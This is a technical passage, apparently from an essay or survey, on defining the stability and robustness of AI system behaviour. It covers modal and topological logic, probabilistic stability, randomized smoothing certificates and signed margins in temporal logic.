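Michael Dummett restricted the principle further, to basic statements. For an AI system, these might be plain outputs such as "acts" or "labels the image as a 7". This restriction also blocks the proof, but it exempts every compound behaviour, including some, such as "acts and notifies the owner", for which it would be sensible to require a stable countermodel.

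Dorothy Edgington proposed that if p is actually true, then in some possible situation someone knows that p is *actually* true. The knower can then be in a different situation from the one they know about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Williamson objected that "actually p" is necessarily true if it is true at all, so the new principle doesn't cover truths that could have been otherwise. He also doubted that someone in another possible world could have a thought specifically about ours.

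The first of these objections also applies to stability. The counterpart of "actually p" is a statement about one fixed state, such as "at a score of 0.62, the agent does not act". This statement is true whatever the current score is, so it is stable in every state. A version of Countermodels built from such statements would hold automatically, so it would no longer test whether a behaviour has a clear counterexample.

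Other solutions change the logic. In intuitionistic logic, a statement does not follow from the denial of its denial, so Fitch's argument shows that there are no unknown truths, but not that every truth is known. Intuitionists still have to accept that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false, which is hard to believe of ordinary facts about the world. Some philosophers prefer a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction can be true without making everything else true. Neither option fits the pausing agent well, because at each score the agent either shows a behaviour or doesn't, so classical logic applies. Changing the logic would also require a new meaning for "does not show φ".

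Van Benthem also points out that Bob can know the Moore sentence about Alice, namely that P is true and she doesn't know it. The equivalent for stability is a second, smaller margin. At 0.62 the agent pauses, but a change of less than 0.05 can make it act, and both facts remain true under every change of less than 0.01. If Countermodels required stability only with the smaller margin, the contradiction in step 5 would disappear. But Theorem 1 would still apply, because it assumes only Robustness with some fixed margin on a connected space.

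### The same theorem about explanations

The theorem leaves □ undefined, so it also applies to notions other than stability. Hornischer reads □φ as "we can explain why the system shows φ". Factivity then means that we can explain only behaviour that occurs. T contains the behaviours that we can explain whenever they occur, so Robustness holds by definition. Moore-closure follows if anyone who can explain a behaviour can also explain why they can explain it. Hornischer thinks they can do this by pointing to the explanation.

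He does not expect all explainable behaviours to be trivial. Being unable to explain why the agent didn't act does not mean we can explain why it did. So Countermodels has to fail, which means there must be some explainable behaviour that the system does not always show, even though nobody can explain in any state why it doesn't show it.

This argument is less secure than the one about stability. It assumes that an explanation of a behaviour also explains it under any logically equivalent description, which is doubtful. Pointing to an explanation also shows that we have one, but may not explain why we have it. Even so, Countermodels is also the principle that fails when stability is defined by open sets instead of a fixed margin.

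## Can stability be defined without a fixed margin?

Since Theorem 1 rules out only a single margin that works for all states, an obvious way to weaken the definition is to let the margin depend on the state:

M, s ⊨ □φ if and only if there is some ε > 0 such that M, s′ ⊨ φ for every state s′ whose distance from s is less than ε.

Here ε may depend on the state, whereas a fixed margin is a single ε chosen in advance and applied to every state.

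### Stability as the interior of a behaviour

Under the new definition, φ is stable at s when some open set contains s and lies within φ. The states where □φ holds therefore make up the interior of φ. *Topological completeness of logics above S4* (2013) dates this reading of □ to work by J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski in the 1930s and 1940s, including their joint paper *The Algebra of Topology* (1944), before Kripke semantics came in the 1950s and 1960s.

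The definition depends only on which sets are open, so it is less sensitive to the choice of distance. For example, the distance between two images could be the largest difference between corresponding pixels or the sum of all the differences. These two distances give different numbers but the same open sets, so a behaviour is stable at the same images under both. A distance based on what the images depict could still give a different result.

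The scores above 0.6 form an open set, so pausing is stable wherever it occurs. In general, φ → □φ holds in every state exactly when φ is open. "Acts" isn't open, because it includes the boundary score 0.6, the only one at which the agent's behaviour is unstable.

The chain argument no longer works. At 0.80 the margin is 0.20, so the agent must still pause after a step down to 0.70. The margin there is 0.10, which allows a step to 0.65, and the next step might go to 0.625. The agent pauses at every score reached this way, but no finite number of steps reaches 0.60. The proof of Theorem 1 divided a path into finitely many steps shorter than ε, but now no single ε works for the whole path.

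### Which principle fails?

If T contains all the globally stable behaviours, which are now the open sets, then three of Hornischer's four principles hold. Factivity holds because the interior of a set lies inside it, and Robustness holds because of how T is chosen. Moore-closure holds because the dual Moore sentence φ ∨ □¬φ is a union of two open sets and so is open. Since pausing is in T and isn't trivial, Theorem 2 implies that the fourth principle, Countermodels, fails.

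It fails for the dual Moore sentence, "pauses, or stably acts", but not for "pauses" itself. "Pauses" has a stable countermodel because the agent stably acts at 0.30. A stable countermodel to the dual Moore sentence would need an open set of scores at which the sentence is false, but it is false only at 0.6, and a single score is not an open set.

Hornischer shows that the same happens for every open behaviour φ that has a decision boundary. The dual Moore sentence is false exactly on that boundary. If the boundary contained a non-empty open set U, then U would contain a φ-state, because every boundary state has φ-states arbitrarily close to it. This is impossible, because φ is open and so contains none of its boundary states.

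Hornischer concludes that on generic inputs an arbitrarily small change cannot trick the system into φ. "Generic" here means that the inputs form an open set with members arbitrarily close to every state. Such a set can still have a low probability, so generic inputs need not be likely. For example, open intervals around every fraction between 0 and 1 form such a set, and they can be so small that their total length is below 0.01.

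One can rescue Countermodels by admitting only regular open behaviours to T. A set is regular open if it is the interior of its closure, where the closure is the set together with its boundary. The scores above 0.6 form a regular open set, because taking the closure adds 0.6 and taking the interior removes it. If an agent paused at every score except exactly 0.7, its behaviour would be open but not regular open, because taking the closure would add 0.7 and taking the interior would not remove it.

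If T contains only regular open behaviours, Countermodels holds. A behaviour without a stable countermodel comes arbitrarily close to every state, so its closure is the whole space, and the only regular open set with that closure is the whole space. But Moore-closure then fails. "Pauses, or stably acts" has a pinhole at 0.6, so it isn't in T, although "pauses" is. The same happens for every regular open behaviour with a boundary. It is reasonable to require that an agent have no pinholes, but anyone who does so can no longer count "cannot be tricked into pausing" as trustworthy.

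### What one can infer from stability

The two definitions support different inferences. With open sets, ◇φ means that the present state shows φ or that states arbitrarily close to it do, whereas with a fixed margin it means that some similar state shows φ.

| Principle | Fixed margin | Open sets |
|---|---|---|
| □φ → φ | holds | holds |
| (□φ ∧ □ψ) → □(φ ∧ ψ) | holds | holds |
| □φ → □□φ | fails | holds |
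| φ → □◇φ | holds | fails |

The principle □φ → □□φ holds when stability is defined with open sets, because the interior of a set is already open, so taking the interior again doesn't change it. Where the agent stably pauses, it also stably stably pauses, and the required score doesn't rise with each □ as it did with a margin of 0.05. This is of limited use to an inspector whose instrument has an error of up to 0.05, because the existence of some margin at the true score doesn't establish that the margin is larger than the error.

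The principle φ → □◇φ means that if the system shows φ, then φ is stably possible. With a fixed margin, the principle holds because similarity is symmetric. If the agent acts at s, then every score s′ similar to s has a similar score at which the agent acts, namely s itself. With open sets, the principle fails at 0.6. The agent acts at 0.6 but pauses at scores just above it. At 0.601, for example, it pauses with a margin of 0.001, so there are no scores arbitrarily close to 0.601 at which it acts.

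Harding and Shapirovsky (2026), in *On Modal Logics of Connectedness in Metric Spaces*, study both kinds of operator in one language. Write □ᵣ for stability with a fixed margin r, and □ for the topological kind. The triangle inequality gives a weaker version of the principle that fails for a fixed margin:

□ᵣ₊ₛφ → □ᵣ□ₛφ.

Therefore, if φ is stable with a margin of 0.10, its stability with a margin of 0.05 is itself stable with a margin of 0.05. The agent has the 0.10 margin at scores of 0.70 and above, the same range where □□(pauses) held before. Another of their axioms amounts to □ᵣφ → □ᵣ□φ, which means that if φ holds at every state closer than r, each of those states also has some margin within which φ holds.

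### Why □ alone cannot describe the shape of a space

The principles that hold for open sets form a system called S4. It consists of classical logic, the rule that provable statements are stable, the principle that stability carries over to logical consequences, and the two principles □φ → φ and □φ → □□φ. McKinsey and Tarski studied metric spaces (sets with a distance) that have no isolated points and satisfy a technical condition called separability. They proved that in any such space, the theorems of S4 are exactly the formulas that hold in every state, whatever behaviours their letters stand for. Later work removed the need for separability, as Goldblatt and Hodkinson (2016) note in *Spatial logic of modal mu-calculus and tangled closure operators*.

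The real line therefore has the same valid formulas as the rational numbers, although the real line is connected and the rationals have gaps. Suppose the agent pauses when its score x satisfies x² > 0.5. If scores can be any real number from 0 to 1, this agent has a boundary state at the square root of 0.5, about 0.7071. That number isn't a fraction, so if scores can only be fractions, there is no boundary state, and the agent's choice to pause or act is stable at every score. No formula built from □ and the ordinary logical connectives is valid for one set of scores and invalid for the other.

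Nor can such formulas separate the real line from certain finite structures. A preorder is a relation in which every state is related to itself, and in which a is related to c whenever a is related to b and b to c. In a preorder, □φ holds at a state when φ holds at every state to which it is related. The original pausing agent, with its threshold of 0.6, fits into a preorder with three states:

- P stands for all scores above 0.6 and is related only to itself.
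- A stands for all scores below 0.6 and is related only to itself.
- B stands for the score 0.6 and is related to itself, to P and to A.

Let "pauses" hold only at P. Then every formula about pausing that uses □ has the same truth value at a score as at the state that represents it. For example, □¬(pauses) fails at B because B is related to P, and it fails at 0.6 because the system pauses at scores arbitrarily close to 0.6.

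Goldblatt and Hodkinson's proof constructs maps of this kind from any metric space without isolated points onto suitable finite preorders. Since S4 has the finite model property, as *Topological Semantics and Decidability* explains, every formula that S4 doesn't prove fails in some finite preorder. Because of the map, the formula also fails on the real line. So the same formulas are valid on the real line and in all finite preorders, and □ alone cannot express Theorem 1's assumption that the allowed states are connected.

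A fixed-margin operator can distinguish more spaces than one without a fixed margin. According to Harding and Shapirovsky, a single such operator is enough to distinguish the real line from the rationals, and spaces of different dimensions from each other, but nobody has found a complete set of axioms for it on Euclidean spaces.

### Adding "everywhere"

Kudinov (2010), in *Topological Modal Logics with Difference Modality*, points out that there are two ways to express more about a space: change the meaning of the operators or add new ones. Valentin Shehtman took the second route in a 1999 paper on an operator meaning "everywhere". With it, and with "somewhere" defined as "not everywhere not", connectedness becomes a formula:

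(somewhere φ) ∧ (somewhere ¬φ) → somewhere (◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ).

The formula means that every behaviour that varies has a decision boundary. It is valid in all connected spaces and no others. *The Baire closure and its logic* (2021) concludes from this that S4 with an "everywhere" operator, but without this formula as an extra axiom, is incomplete for every connected space.

Adding the formula gives the system S4.UC. Shehtman claimed that it is complete for every connected, separable metric space without isolated points. He and Kudinov later found a gap in the proof and limited the claim to Euclidean spaces. Goldblatt and Hodkinson then proved the general result, without assuming separability.

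Harding and Shapirovsky give the matching formula for a fixed margin a:

(somewhere φ) ∧ (somewhere ¬φ) → somewhere (φ ∧ ◇ₐ¬φ).

This formula expresses Theorem 1, because φ ∧ ◇ₐ¬φ means that the system shows φ but not stably. It is valid exactly when chains of steps shorter than the margin a link all the states. It guarantees an unstable state inside φ, whereas Shehtman's formula guarantees only a state on the boundary of φ, which may belong to φ or ¬φ. Pausing can therefore be topologically stable at every score where it occurs. Harding and Shapirovsky also axiomatise connected metric spaces for a language with topological stability, "everywhere" and one fixed margin. The problem remains open for several margins.

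### Choosing which side is fragile

A boundary state can belong to either side, but it must belong to one of them. So on a connected space, if a behaviour is present in some states and absent in others, its presence and absence cannot both be stable wherever they occur, and the designer has to choose which one is fragile.

The pausing agent acts at exactly 0.6, so acting is fragile and pausing is stable. If the designer changes the rule from "above 0.6" to "0.6 or above", the agent pauses at 0.6, which makes pausing fragile and acting stable. The second rule is more cautious because it makes the risky behaviour, acting, stable. The agent never acts at a score where an arbitrarily small increase would have made it ask for approval.

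An "abstain" answer also works better here than with a fixed margin. If the agent abstains from 0.575 to 0.625, including both endpoints, then "acts" and "pauses" are both open, so both are stable wherever they occur. The designer can therefore confine all the topological instability to abstention, which is fragile only at 0.575 and 0.625.

An instrument with any error could not show whether an agent follows the rule "above 0.6" or the rule "0.6 or above". *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) notes that a set and its closure are indistinguishable under imprecision, because for every δ > 0 the same states lie within δ of each.

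### Continuous networks pass the test automatically

Hornischer argues that topological stability is too weak to capture what people mean by a robust system. His example is a network that takes an image s and outputs N(s), an estimate of the probability that the image shows a stop sign. The classifier answers "yes" when N(s) is above 0.9. Typical neural networks compute continuous functions, so the set of inputs with N(s) above 0.9 is open, and the answer "yes" is therefore globally stable. This argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights.

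Topological stability guarantees little, because it requires only that the margin be positive. Suppose that K is a Lipschitz bound for N. A "yes" at s then stays "yes" under any change smaller than (N(s) − 0.9)/K. If N(s) is 0.95 and K is 10,000, the guaranteed margin is 0.000005. The adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues found are also consistent with topological stability, since each lay at some positive distance from the original picture.

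The verdict also depends on whether the threshold is strict. If the classifier answers "yes" at 0.9 or above, and N takes values on both sides of 0.9, then "yes" is no longer open and the classifier fails the test. Yet the two classifiers differ only on images where N(s) is exactly 0.9.

Rounding makes the problem worse. If the pausing agent's scores have only two decimals, no other score is less than 0.01 from 0.60, so the set containing just 0.60 is open. The same is true of every other score, so every set of scores is open and every behaviour is stable, including acting at 0.60 when the agent pauses at 0.61. Theorem 1 still holds after rounding because a margin of 0.05 includes the neighbouring scores.

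Requiring a minimum margin would answer the objection, but that margin would be fixed, so Theorem 1 would apply again. Hornischer's other suggestion is to keep the definition and change the topology. The pixel-based topology has too many open sets. One based on which images people find similar should have fewer, so that not every continuous network would satisfy the definition.

### A topology built from clear cases

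In July 2026 Pichler and Tagliaferri took up this suggestion. They ask the modeller to mark clear cases instead of starting from a distance. For a label p, let v(p) be the set of inputs that the classifier labels p. The modeller picks a subset r(p) of v(p) containing inputs whose label should survive small changes, such as cleanly written 8s, and leaves out the doubtful ones.

Nobody can list every clear 8, so they propose training a classifier with two kinds of label, "8" and "robust 8". It would learn a broad region for the digit and a smaller core of clear cases. The topology is then the smallest one in which every core r(p) is open. It consists of the empty set, the whole space, every overlap of finitely many cores, and every union of those overlaps.

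Pichler and Tagliaferri call the outcome a minimal robust model. Many other topologies also make the clear cases open. At the opposite extreme, every set is open, so every behaviour is stable. Pichler and Tagliaferri prove that the minimal model is the strictest for behaviours described without □. If such a behaviour is stable at some input in the minimal model, it is stable there in every other model that respects the modeller's choices.

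They also add an operator, φ ⇛ ψ, read "φ robustly implies ψ". It holds when φ is stable in at least one state and ψ holds in every state where φ is stable. With the ordinary topology on scores, "acts" robustly implies "the score is below 0.6". The plain implication fails because the agent also acts at exactly 0.6, but the robust implication excludes that case because acting is not stable there.

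If the definition did not require at least one stable state, a behaviour that was never stable would robustly imply everything. For instance, "the score is exactly 0.6" would robustly imply "pauses", although the agent acts at that score. One unusual effect of the requirement is that a behaviour robustly implies itself only if it is stable somewhere. Another is that "acts" robustly implies "the score is at most 0.6", but the stronger statement "acts, and the score is exactly 0.6" does not.

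### The eight images

Pichler and Tagliaferri illustrate the method with eight handwritten digits. They assign the labels by hand and don't train a classifier.

| Image | Label | Two clear circles | Straight line | Marked as a clear 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| s₂ | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| s₃ | 8 | yes | no | yes |
| s₄ | 8 | no | no | no |
| s₅ | 8 | no | no | no |
| s₆ | 7 | no | yes | no |
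| s₇ | 7 | no | no | no |
| s₈ | 7 | no | yes | no |

The modeller marks no other clear cases, so there are only three open sets: the empty set, {s₁, s₂, s₃}, and all eight images. The label 8 is stable at s₁, s₂ and s₃ but not at s₄ or s₅. "Two clear circles" is stable at the same three images, although the modeller said nothing about circles. The label 7 and "straight line" are not stable at any image, because neither contains a non-empty open set.

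Every stable 8 in the example has two clear circles, so "8" robustly implies "two clear circles", even though the unstable 8s s₄ and s₅ lack them. "8" does not robustly imply "straight line", because s₃ is a stable 8 without one. "7" doesn't robustly imply "straight line" either, because no 7 is stable. Pichler and Tagliaferri interpret this to mean that the available pictures of 7s are too poor to support any such connection.

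The example also shows how much stability depends on the modeller's marks. The only open set that contains s₆ is the set of all eight images, so in this topology every 8 counts as similar to that 7. If the modeller had also marked s₆ and s₈ as clear 7s, without changing the classifier's labels, then {s₆, s₈} would be open, the label 7 would be stable at both images, and "7" would robustly imply "straight line".

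### How far does this answer the objection?

The new topology avoids Hornischer's objection, because a continuous network no longer passes automatically. In the example, the label 7 isn't stable, whatever function produced it. But the clear cases are stable because of the modeller's decision, and the construction doesn't test their stability.

This matters most for adversarial examples, such as a picture that any person would call a clear 8 but that the classifier labels 3. The construction requires the classifier to label every clear 8 as an 8, so the modeller cannot mark this picture as a clear 8. If the modeller leaves it out, a nearly identical picture with the right label can still wrongly count as a stable 8. One repair would be to make the set of *all* pictures that people regard as clear 8s open, however the classifier labels them, and to put no smaller open set around any of them.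 A single mislabelled picture in that set would then make the label 8 unstable throughout it. This would be closer to the human notion of similarity that Hornischer had in mind, but it would need human judgments that don't depend on the classifier.

Training a classifier to recognise the core doesn't remove the difficulty. Whether a new picture counts as a "robust 8" would then depend on that classifier, which may have its own adversarial examples.

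On the logical side, Pichler and Tagliaferri acknowledge that their operator adds no expressive power to S4 with "everywhere". One can define φ ⇛ ψ as

(somewhere □φ) ∧ everywhere (□φ → ψ),

and "everywhere φ" is the same as "a tautology robustly implies φ". The operator is a convenient abbreviation for a pattern that matters in classification. In particular, it cannot express the size of a margin. They name adding a measure of how robust a classification is as future work.

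Pichler and Tagliaferri's axioms are complete for the class of all topological spaces, but they leave Euclidean spaces with the usual topology for later. Much of that gap looks easy to close. Since the two languages are equivalent, Goldblatt and Hodkinson's theorem applies to Euclidean spaces once the connectedness formula is added as an axiom. That theorem covers single formulas, whereas Pichler and Tagliaferri's also covers inferences from infinitely many premises. Goldblatt and Hodkinson show that this stronger form of completeness fails in general once the language contains "everywhere", so it may not carry over to Euclidean spaces. The harder, practical problem is deciding which pictures to mark, which a completeness theorem for Euclidean spaces would not settle.

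### Working with sets of inputs

Another option is domain theory, a branch of mathematics for computing with approximations, which it orders by how much information they contain. Eugenio Moggi and colleagues used it to analyse robustness, mainly in systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, and Zhou and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks. The method takes a closed set of inputs, such as an interval of scores, rather than a single input, and computes a set that contains every possible output, where a smaller set carries more information.

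For the pausing agent, the answer is "pause" for the interval from 0.61 to 0.63 and "act or pause" for the interval from 0.58 to 0.61. An approximation is robust in this framework if slightly enlarging the input set never makes the answer suddenly less precise. The framework also uses interiors, since one interval properly approximates another only if it contains the other in its interior. For example, [0, 2] doesn't properly approximate [0, 1], because the two share an endpoint.

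Zhou and colleagues prove that every standard feedforward classifier has a tightest robust approximation. For the pausing agent, this approximation gives "act" below 0.6, "pause" above it and "act or pause" at exactly 0.6. It is the same whether the original rule was "above 0.6" or "0.6 or above", so this approach treats the two sides of the boundary equally, and the designer doesn't have to make a choice that nobody could observe. However, it doesn't determine what the agent does at exactly 0.6.

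The approach also recovers some of the information about margins that a purely topological definition discards. Zhou and colleagues give an algorithm that computes upper bounds on how fast a network's output can change near a given input. It rounds every interval outwards so that errors in the computer's arithmetic cannot make a bound too low. The exact rate is hard even to approximate for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Faster methods can underestimate the rate and so overstate the margin. Zhou and colleagues' method doesn't scale to large networks, and they see it as mainly useful for checking the faster ones.

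## Can stability be measured by degree or by probability?

Requiring a fixed margin rules out every behaviour that varies on a connected space, while defining stability with the ordinary open sets counts almost every neural network as stable. Both definitions also classify behaviour only as stable or not stable. Researchers have tried to quantify stability by the probability of the behaviour when the state varies at random, and by the distance from the state to the nearest failure.

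### Stability as high probability

For each state s, let Mₛ be a probability distribution over states, in which states similar to s are more likely than dissimilar ones. Hornischer picks a threshold τ (tau) between 0 and 1 and defines

M, s ⊨ □φ if and only if Mₛ(φ) > τ,

where Mₛ(φ) is the probability that a state drawn from Mₛ shows φ. As before, ◇φ is short for ¬□¬φ, so it now means that this probability is at least 1 − τ. Distant states still count, but very little, so there is no sharp cut-off at a distance ε.

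Suppose normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 disturbs the pausing agent's score. The agent pauses with probability 0.66 from a score of 0.62, and with probability 0.98 from a score of 0.70. If τ is 0.9, it pauses stably at scores above 0.664, which leaves a band between 0.6 and 0.664 where it pauses but not stably. The band disappears if τ is 0.5, because the agent is more likely than not to pause at every score above 0.6. Pausing is then globally stable without being trivial, but a probability just above one half is a weak guarantee.

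Hornischer considers this definition a promising middle way. It allows non-trivial stable behaviour, and a network no longer counts as stable just because it is continuous, since noise near the decision boundary often moves the input across it.

### Factivity and combination

High probability does not imply truth, so Factivity (□φ → φ) fails. Suppose a software fault makes the agent act at scores between 0.700 and 0.701. At 0.7005, the noise moves the score out of this range more than 99% of the time, and the probability of pausing is 0.97. With τ = 0.9, the agent therefore counts as stably pausing at 0.7005, even though it acts at that score.

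The same fault shows why a probabilistic definition is weak against attackers. At 0.702, pausing also counts as stable under this definition, although a drop of 0.0015 would make the agent act. The adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues follow the same pattern.

The combination of two stable behaviours is also no longer guaranteed to be stable. Hornischer gives an example with three states, a, b and c, in which each state assigns probability 1/2 to itself and 1/4 to each of the others. If τ is 2/3, behaviours that hold on exactly {a, b} and {a, c} are each stable at a, because each set has probability 3/4 from a. Their combination holds only on {a}, which has probability 1/2, so it is not stable there.

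An engineer might show that an agent meets each of ten safety requirements with a probability just above 0.9. If the requirements fail in different states, the probability that the agent meets all ten could be close to zero. This is a version of the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket will very probably lose, but one is certain to win. Hornischer suggests borrowing from Hannes Leitgeb's theory of belief, which avoids the paradox by requiring a probability to stay high when further information is added.

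### τ-coherence and Corollary 3

Hornischer's Theorem 2 still applies wherever Weak-factivity holds, that is, □φ → ◇φ and □◇φ → ◇φ. The first holds whenever τ is at least 1/2. The second holds if M is τ-coherent, which means that for every state s and every set of states A,

if Mₛ(A) > τ, then Mₛ({t : Mₜ(A) ≤ τ}) ≤ τ.

In words, if A is likely from s, then the states from which A is not likely must not themselves be likely from s.

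M is not τ-coherent if, for example, τ = 2/3 and M has two states, a and b, that each assign probability 3/4 to the other and 1/4 to themselves. The set {b} is likely from a, but it isn't likely from b, which is where one is likely to land from a. Hornischer argues that similarity shouldn't work like this, since a state ought to be fairly similar to itself. He proves that M is τ-coherent whenever each state assigns itself a probability of at least 1 − τ.

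Ordinary measurement noise does not meet that condition, because a normal distribution gives each individual score a probability of zero. The noise on the pausing agent's score is not τ-coherent for τ = 0.9. If the starting score is 0.5, the noisy score lies between 0.4175 and 0.5825 with probability 0.901. If the starting score is more than 0.004 away from 0.5, that probability is below 0.9, and the noise moves the score by at least 0.004 about 94% of the time. Weak-factivity can therefore fail for some behaviours under realistic noise, and the theorem does not apply to those behaviours.

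Where Weak-factivity does hold, Hornischer's Corollary 3 gives a probabilistic counterpart of Theorem 1 for a finite set of states and a τ of at least 1/2. If Robustness, Countermodels and Moore-closure also hold, no trustworthy behaviour has a probability between 1 − τ and τ in any state. With τ = 0.9, every such behaviour has a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 in every state. If the probability changes only slightly from each state to the next, it cannot jump from one range to the other.

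A two-state example shows that giving up one principle is enough to avoid this. Let τ be 2/3, let the agent pause in state a and act in state b, and let "pauses" be the only behaviour in T.

| Starting state | Probability of a | Probability of b | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3/4 | 1/4 | pauses |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | acts |

"Pauses" is not trivial, because its probability from b is 1/2, which lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Weak-factivity holds because each state assigns itself at least 1/3. Robustness holds because the agent pauses only in a, and from there pausing has probability 3/4. Acting has probability at most 1/2 from either state, so it is not stable in either. "Pauses, or stably acts" is therefore the same behaviour as "pauses", so Moore-closure holds. Countermodels fails because the agent acts in b but doesn't stably act anywhere.

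This failure is worse than the one with open sets because "pauses" itself has no clear counterexamples. With open sets, only its dual Moore sentence lacked one. Nobody would want to copy this design, but the example proves that the principles other than Countermodels are compatible with a non-trivial behaviour.

The probabilistic definition suits language models better, because they choose their words partly at random. Hornischer defines a state as a pair of a prompt and an output, and M keeps the prompt and draws a new output. A model that mentions Paris in its answer does so stably if it would probably mention Paris again. If a model refuses a prompt in 95% of draws and τ is 0.9, "refuses" is stable for that prompt, even in a draw where the model complied.

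This M is always τ-coherent, because every output it can draw for a prompt has the same distribution. Triviality is also harmless here. It means that the model refuses each prompt either more than 90% or less than 10% of the time, which a designer would want, and it doesn't restrict how different prompts compare. However, a model that is stable in this sense may still behave differently when a prompt is reworded. To cover rewording, M would have to vary the prompt as well.

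### From probability to a guaranteed distance

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) connects the probabilistic approach with distances. The method replaces a classifier f by a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input x, g adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x, many times over, and picks the class that f assigns most often. Suppose that f assigns one class to the noisy copies with probability p, where p is above 1/2. Then g gives the same answer at every input closer to x than

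R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the guaranteed radius is about 0.58.

To see why, suppose that someone moves the input by a distance d. The noisy copies move with it, and some leave the region where f gives the original answer. For a given p, the probability of that answer falls most if the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even then, the probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is above 1/2 as long as d is less than R.

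| Probability of the top class | Guaranteed radius with σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0 |

The radius shrinks to zero at the boundary of g, where the top class has probability 1/2. Smoothing therefore provides a margin that varies by input, but Theorem 1 still rules out a single margin for all inputs. For the pausing agent, the scores above 0.6 form the worst-case region, so the formula is exact. At a score of 0.62, with noise of 0.05, it gives a radius of 0.02, the distance to the threshold.

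The guarantee applies to the smoothed function g but not to the original function f. Smoothing the faulty agent produces a new agent that pauses at 0.7005, because the original pauses at most nearby scores. The original still acts at 0.7005, so the fault is repaired only for someone who deploys the smoothed version.

In practice, p must be estimated by sampling, which limits the radius. If f gives the same answer for each of 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which yields a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 0.95.

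Text is harder, because one cannot add normal noise to words. One alternative is to delete each word of a prompt at random with probability 0.9 and take the model's most frequent response to what remains. If an attacker inserts k words, all of them are deleted with probability 0.9ᵏ, leaving a random fragment of the original prompt. If the model refuses 99% of such fragments, it refuses at least 0.99 × 0.9ᵏ of the fragments of the new prompt. For up to six inserted words, this is more than half, so refusal is still the most frequent response. A single added sentence, such as the one that Rodríguez Salgado used to change the choices of several leading models, is usually longer than that. The method would also make the model of little use, because it would see only about a tenth of each prompt.

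The meaning of a radius also depends on how distance is measured. Smoothing with normal noise measures it as the square root of the sum of squared differences. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.58 allows an attacker to change one value by more than half the scale. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values, each can change by only 0.0015, less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

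### Signed margins

Instead of a probability, one can compute how far a system is from breaking a requirement. Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, and later Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler, did this for temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, sets out the rules. Each statement receives a signed margin, which is positive if the statement is true with room to spare and negative if it is clearly false:

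- The margin of a basic condition is a number such as "distance minus 2".
- "Not φ" has the margin of φ with the sign reversed.
- "φ and ψ" has the smaller of the two margins, and "φ or ψ" the larger.
- "Always φ" has the lowest margin that φ reaches during the period, and "eventually φ" the highest.

Suppose that a robot must always stay more than 2 metres from a person, and that the measured distances are 5, 3.2, 2.4 and 4 metres. The margins are 3, 1.2, 0.4 and 2, and the requirement's overall margin is the smallest of these, 0.4. If every distance changes by less than 0.4, the robot still meets the requirement. If the robot must also come within 2.5 metres at some point, that second requirement has a margin of 0.1, and so do the two requirements combined.

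The guarantee also holds for more complicated requirements, because the minimum or maximum of several numbers never changes by more than the largest change in any one of them. Renganathan proves that if two runs differ by at most d at every moment, their margins differ by at most C·d. C depends only on how steeply the basic conditions respond to changes, and it is 1 in the robot example.

For the pausing agent, the margin of "pauses" is x − 0.6, or 0.02 at a score of 0.62. Both earlier definitions of stability can be stated using this margin. Pausing is topologically stable where the margin is positive, and stable with a fixed margin of 0.05 where it is at least 0.05. If two requirements each have a margin of at least 0.05, their joint margin is also at least 0.05, whereas the probability of meeting both requirements can be lower than the probability of meeting either one.

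Theorem 1 still applies, because a margin that varies continuously from positive to negative must pass through every value in between. But a designer can now describe how the margins vary. Following Ruan and colleagues, Hornischer suggests the average margin over all inputs as a weaker substitute for a fixed margin. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pausing agent's average distance from its threshold is 0.26. This average gives little information about scores near 0.6, where the agent is most likely to switch.

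A margin of exactly zero doesn't show whether a rule is true or false. At 0.6, the rules "above 0.6" and "0.6 or above" both have margin zero, but the first is false and the second is true. Calculated margins can also be too low. "Pauses or doesn't pause" is always true, but its calculated margin at 0.62 is only 0.02, the larger of 0.02 and −0.02, even though no change could make it false. A positive margin guarantees safety against changes smaller than the margin, but a low margin doesn't prove that a small change could cause a failure.

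Signed margins also depend on the choice of units, unlike the topological definition. Suppose a robot has a margin of 0.4 metres on distance and 0.3 metres per second on speed. The combined margin is the smaller number, 0.3, so speed looks like the weak point. If someone measures distance in kilometres instead, the combined margin falls to 0.0004, and distance looks like the weak point. The sign stays the same, but the size is meaningful only if the designer has chosen scales on which equal numbers are equally serious.

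### Margins of random runs

Renganathan treats the margin itself as a random quantity, for systems whose behaviour over time is partly random. This yields a bound on how much a disturbance can change the probability that a system meets a requirement. Let S be the margin of the original run and Δ the largest difference between the original and the disturbed run over the relevant period. For any η > 0, the probability of meeting the requirement changes by at most

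P(|S| ≤ C·η) + P(Δ > η).

The verdict can change only if the run was close to the boundary or the disturbance was large. If C is 1, the margin is within 0.1 of zero in 2% of runs, and the disturbance exceeds 0.1 in 1% of runs, the probability of meeting the requirement changes by at most three percentage points. Two systems that meet a requirement equally often can therefore differ greatly in stability, because one may have many runs that only just succeed.

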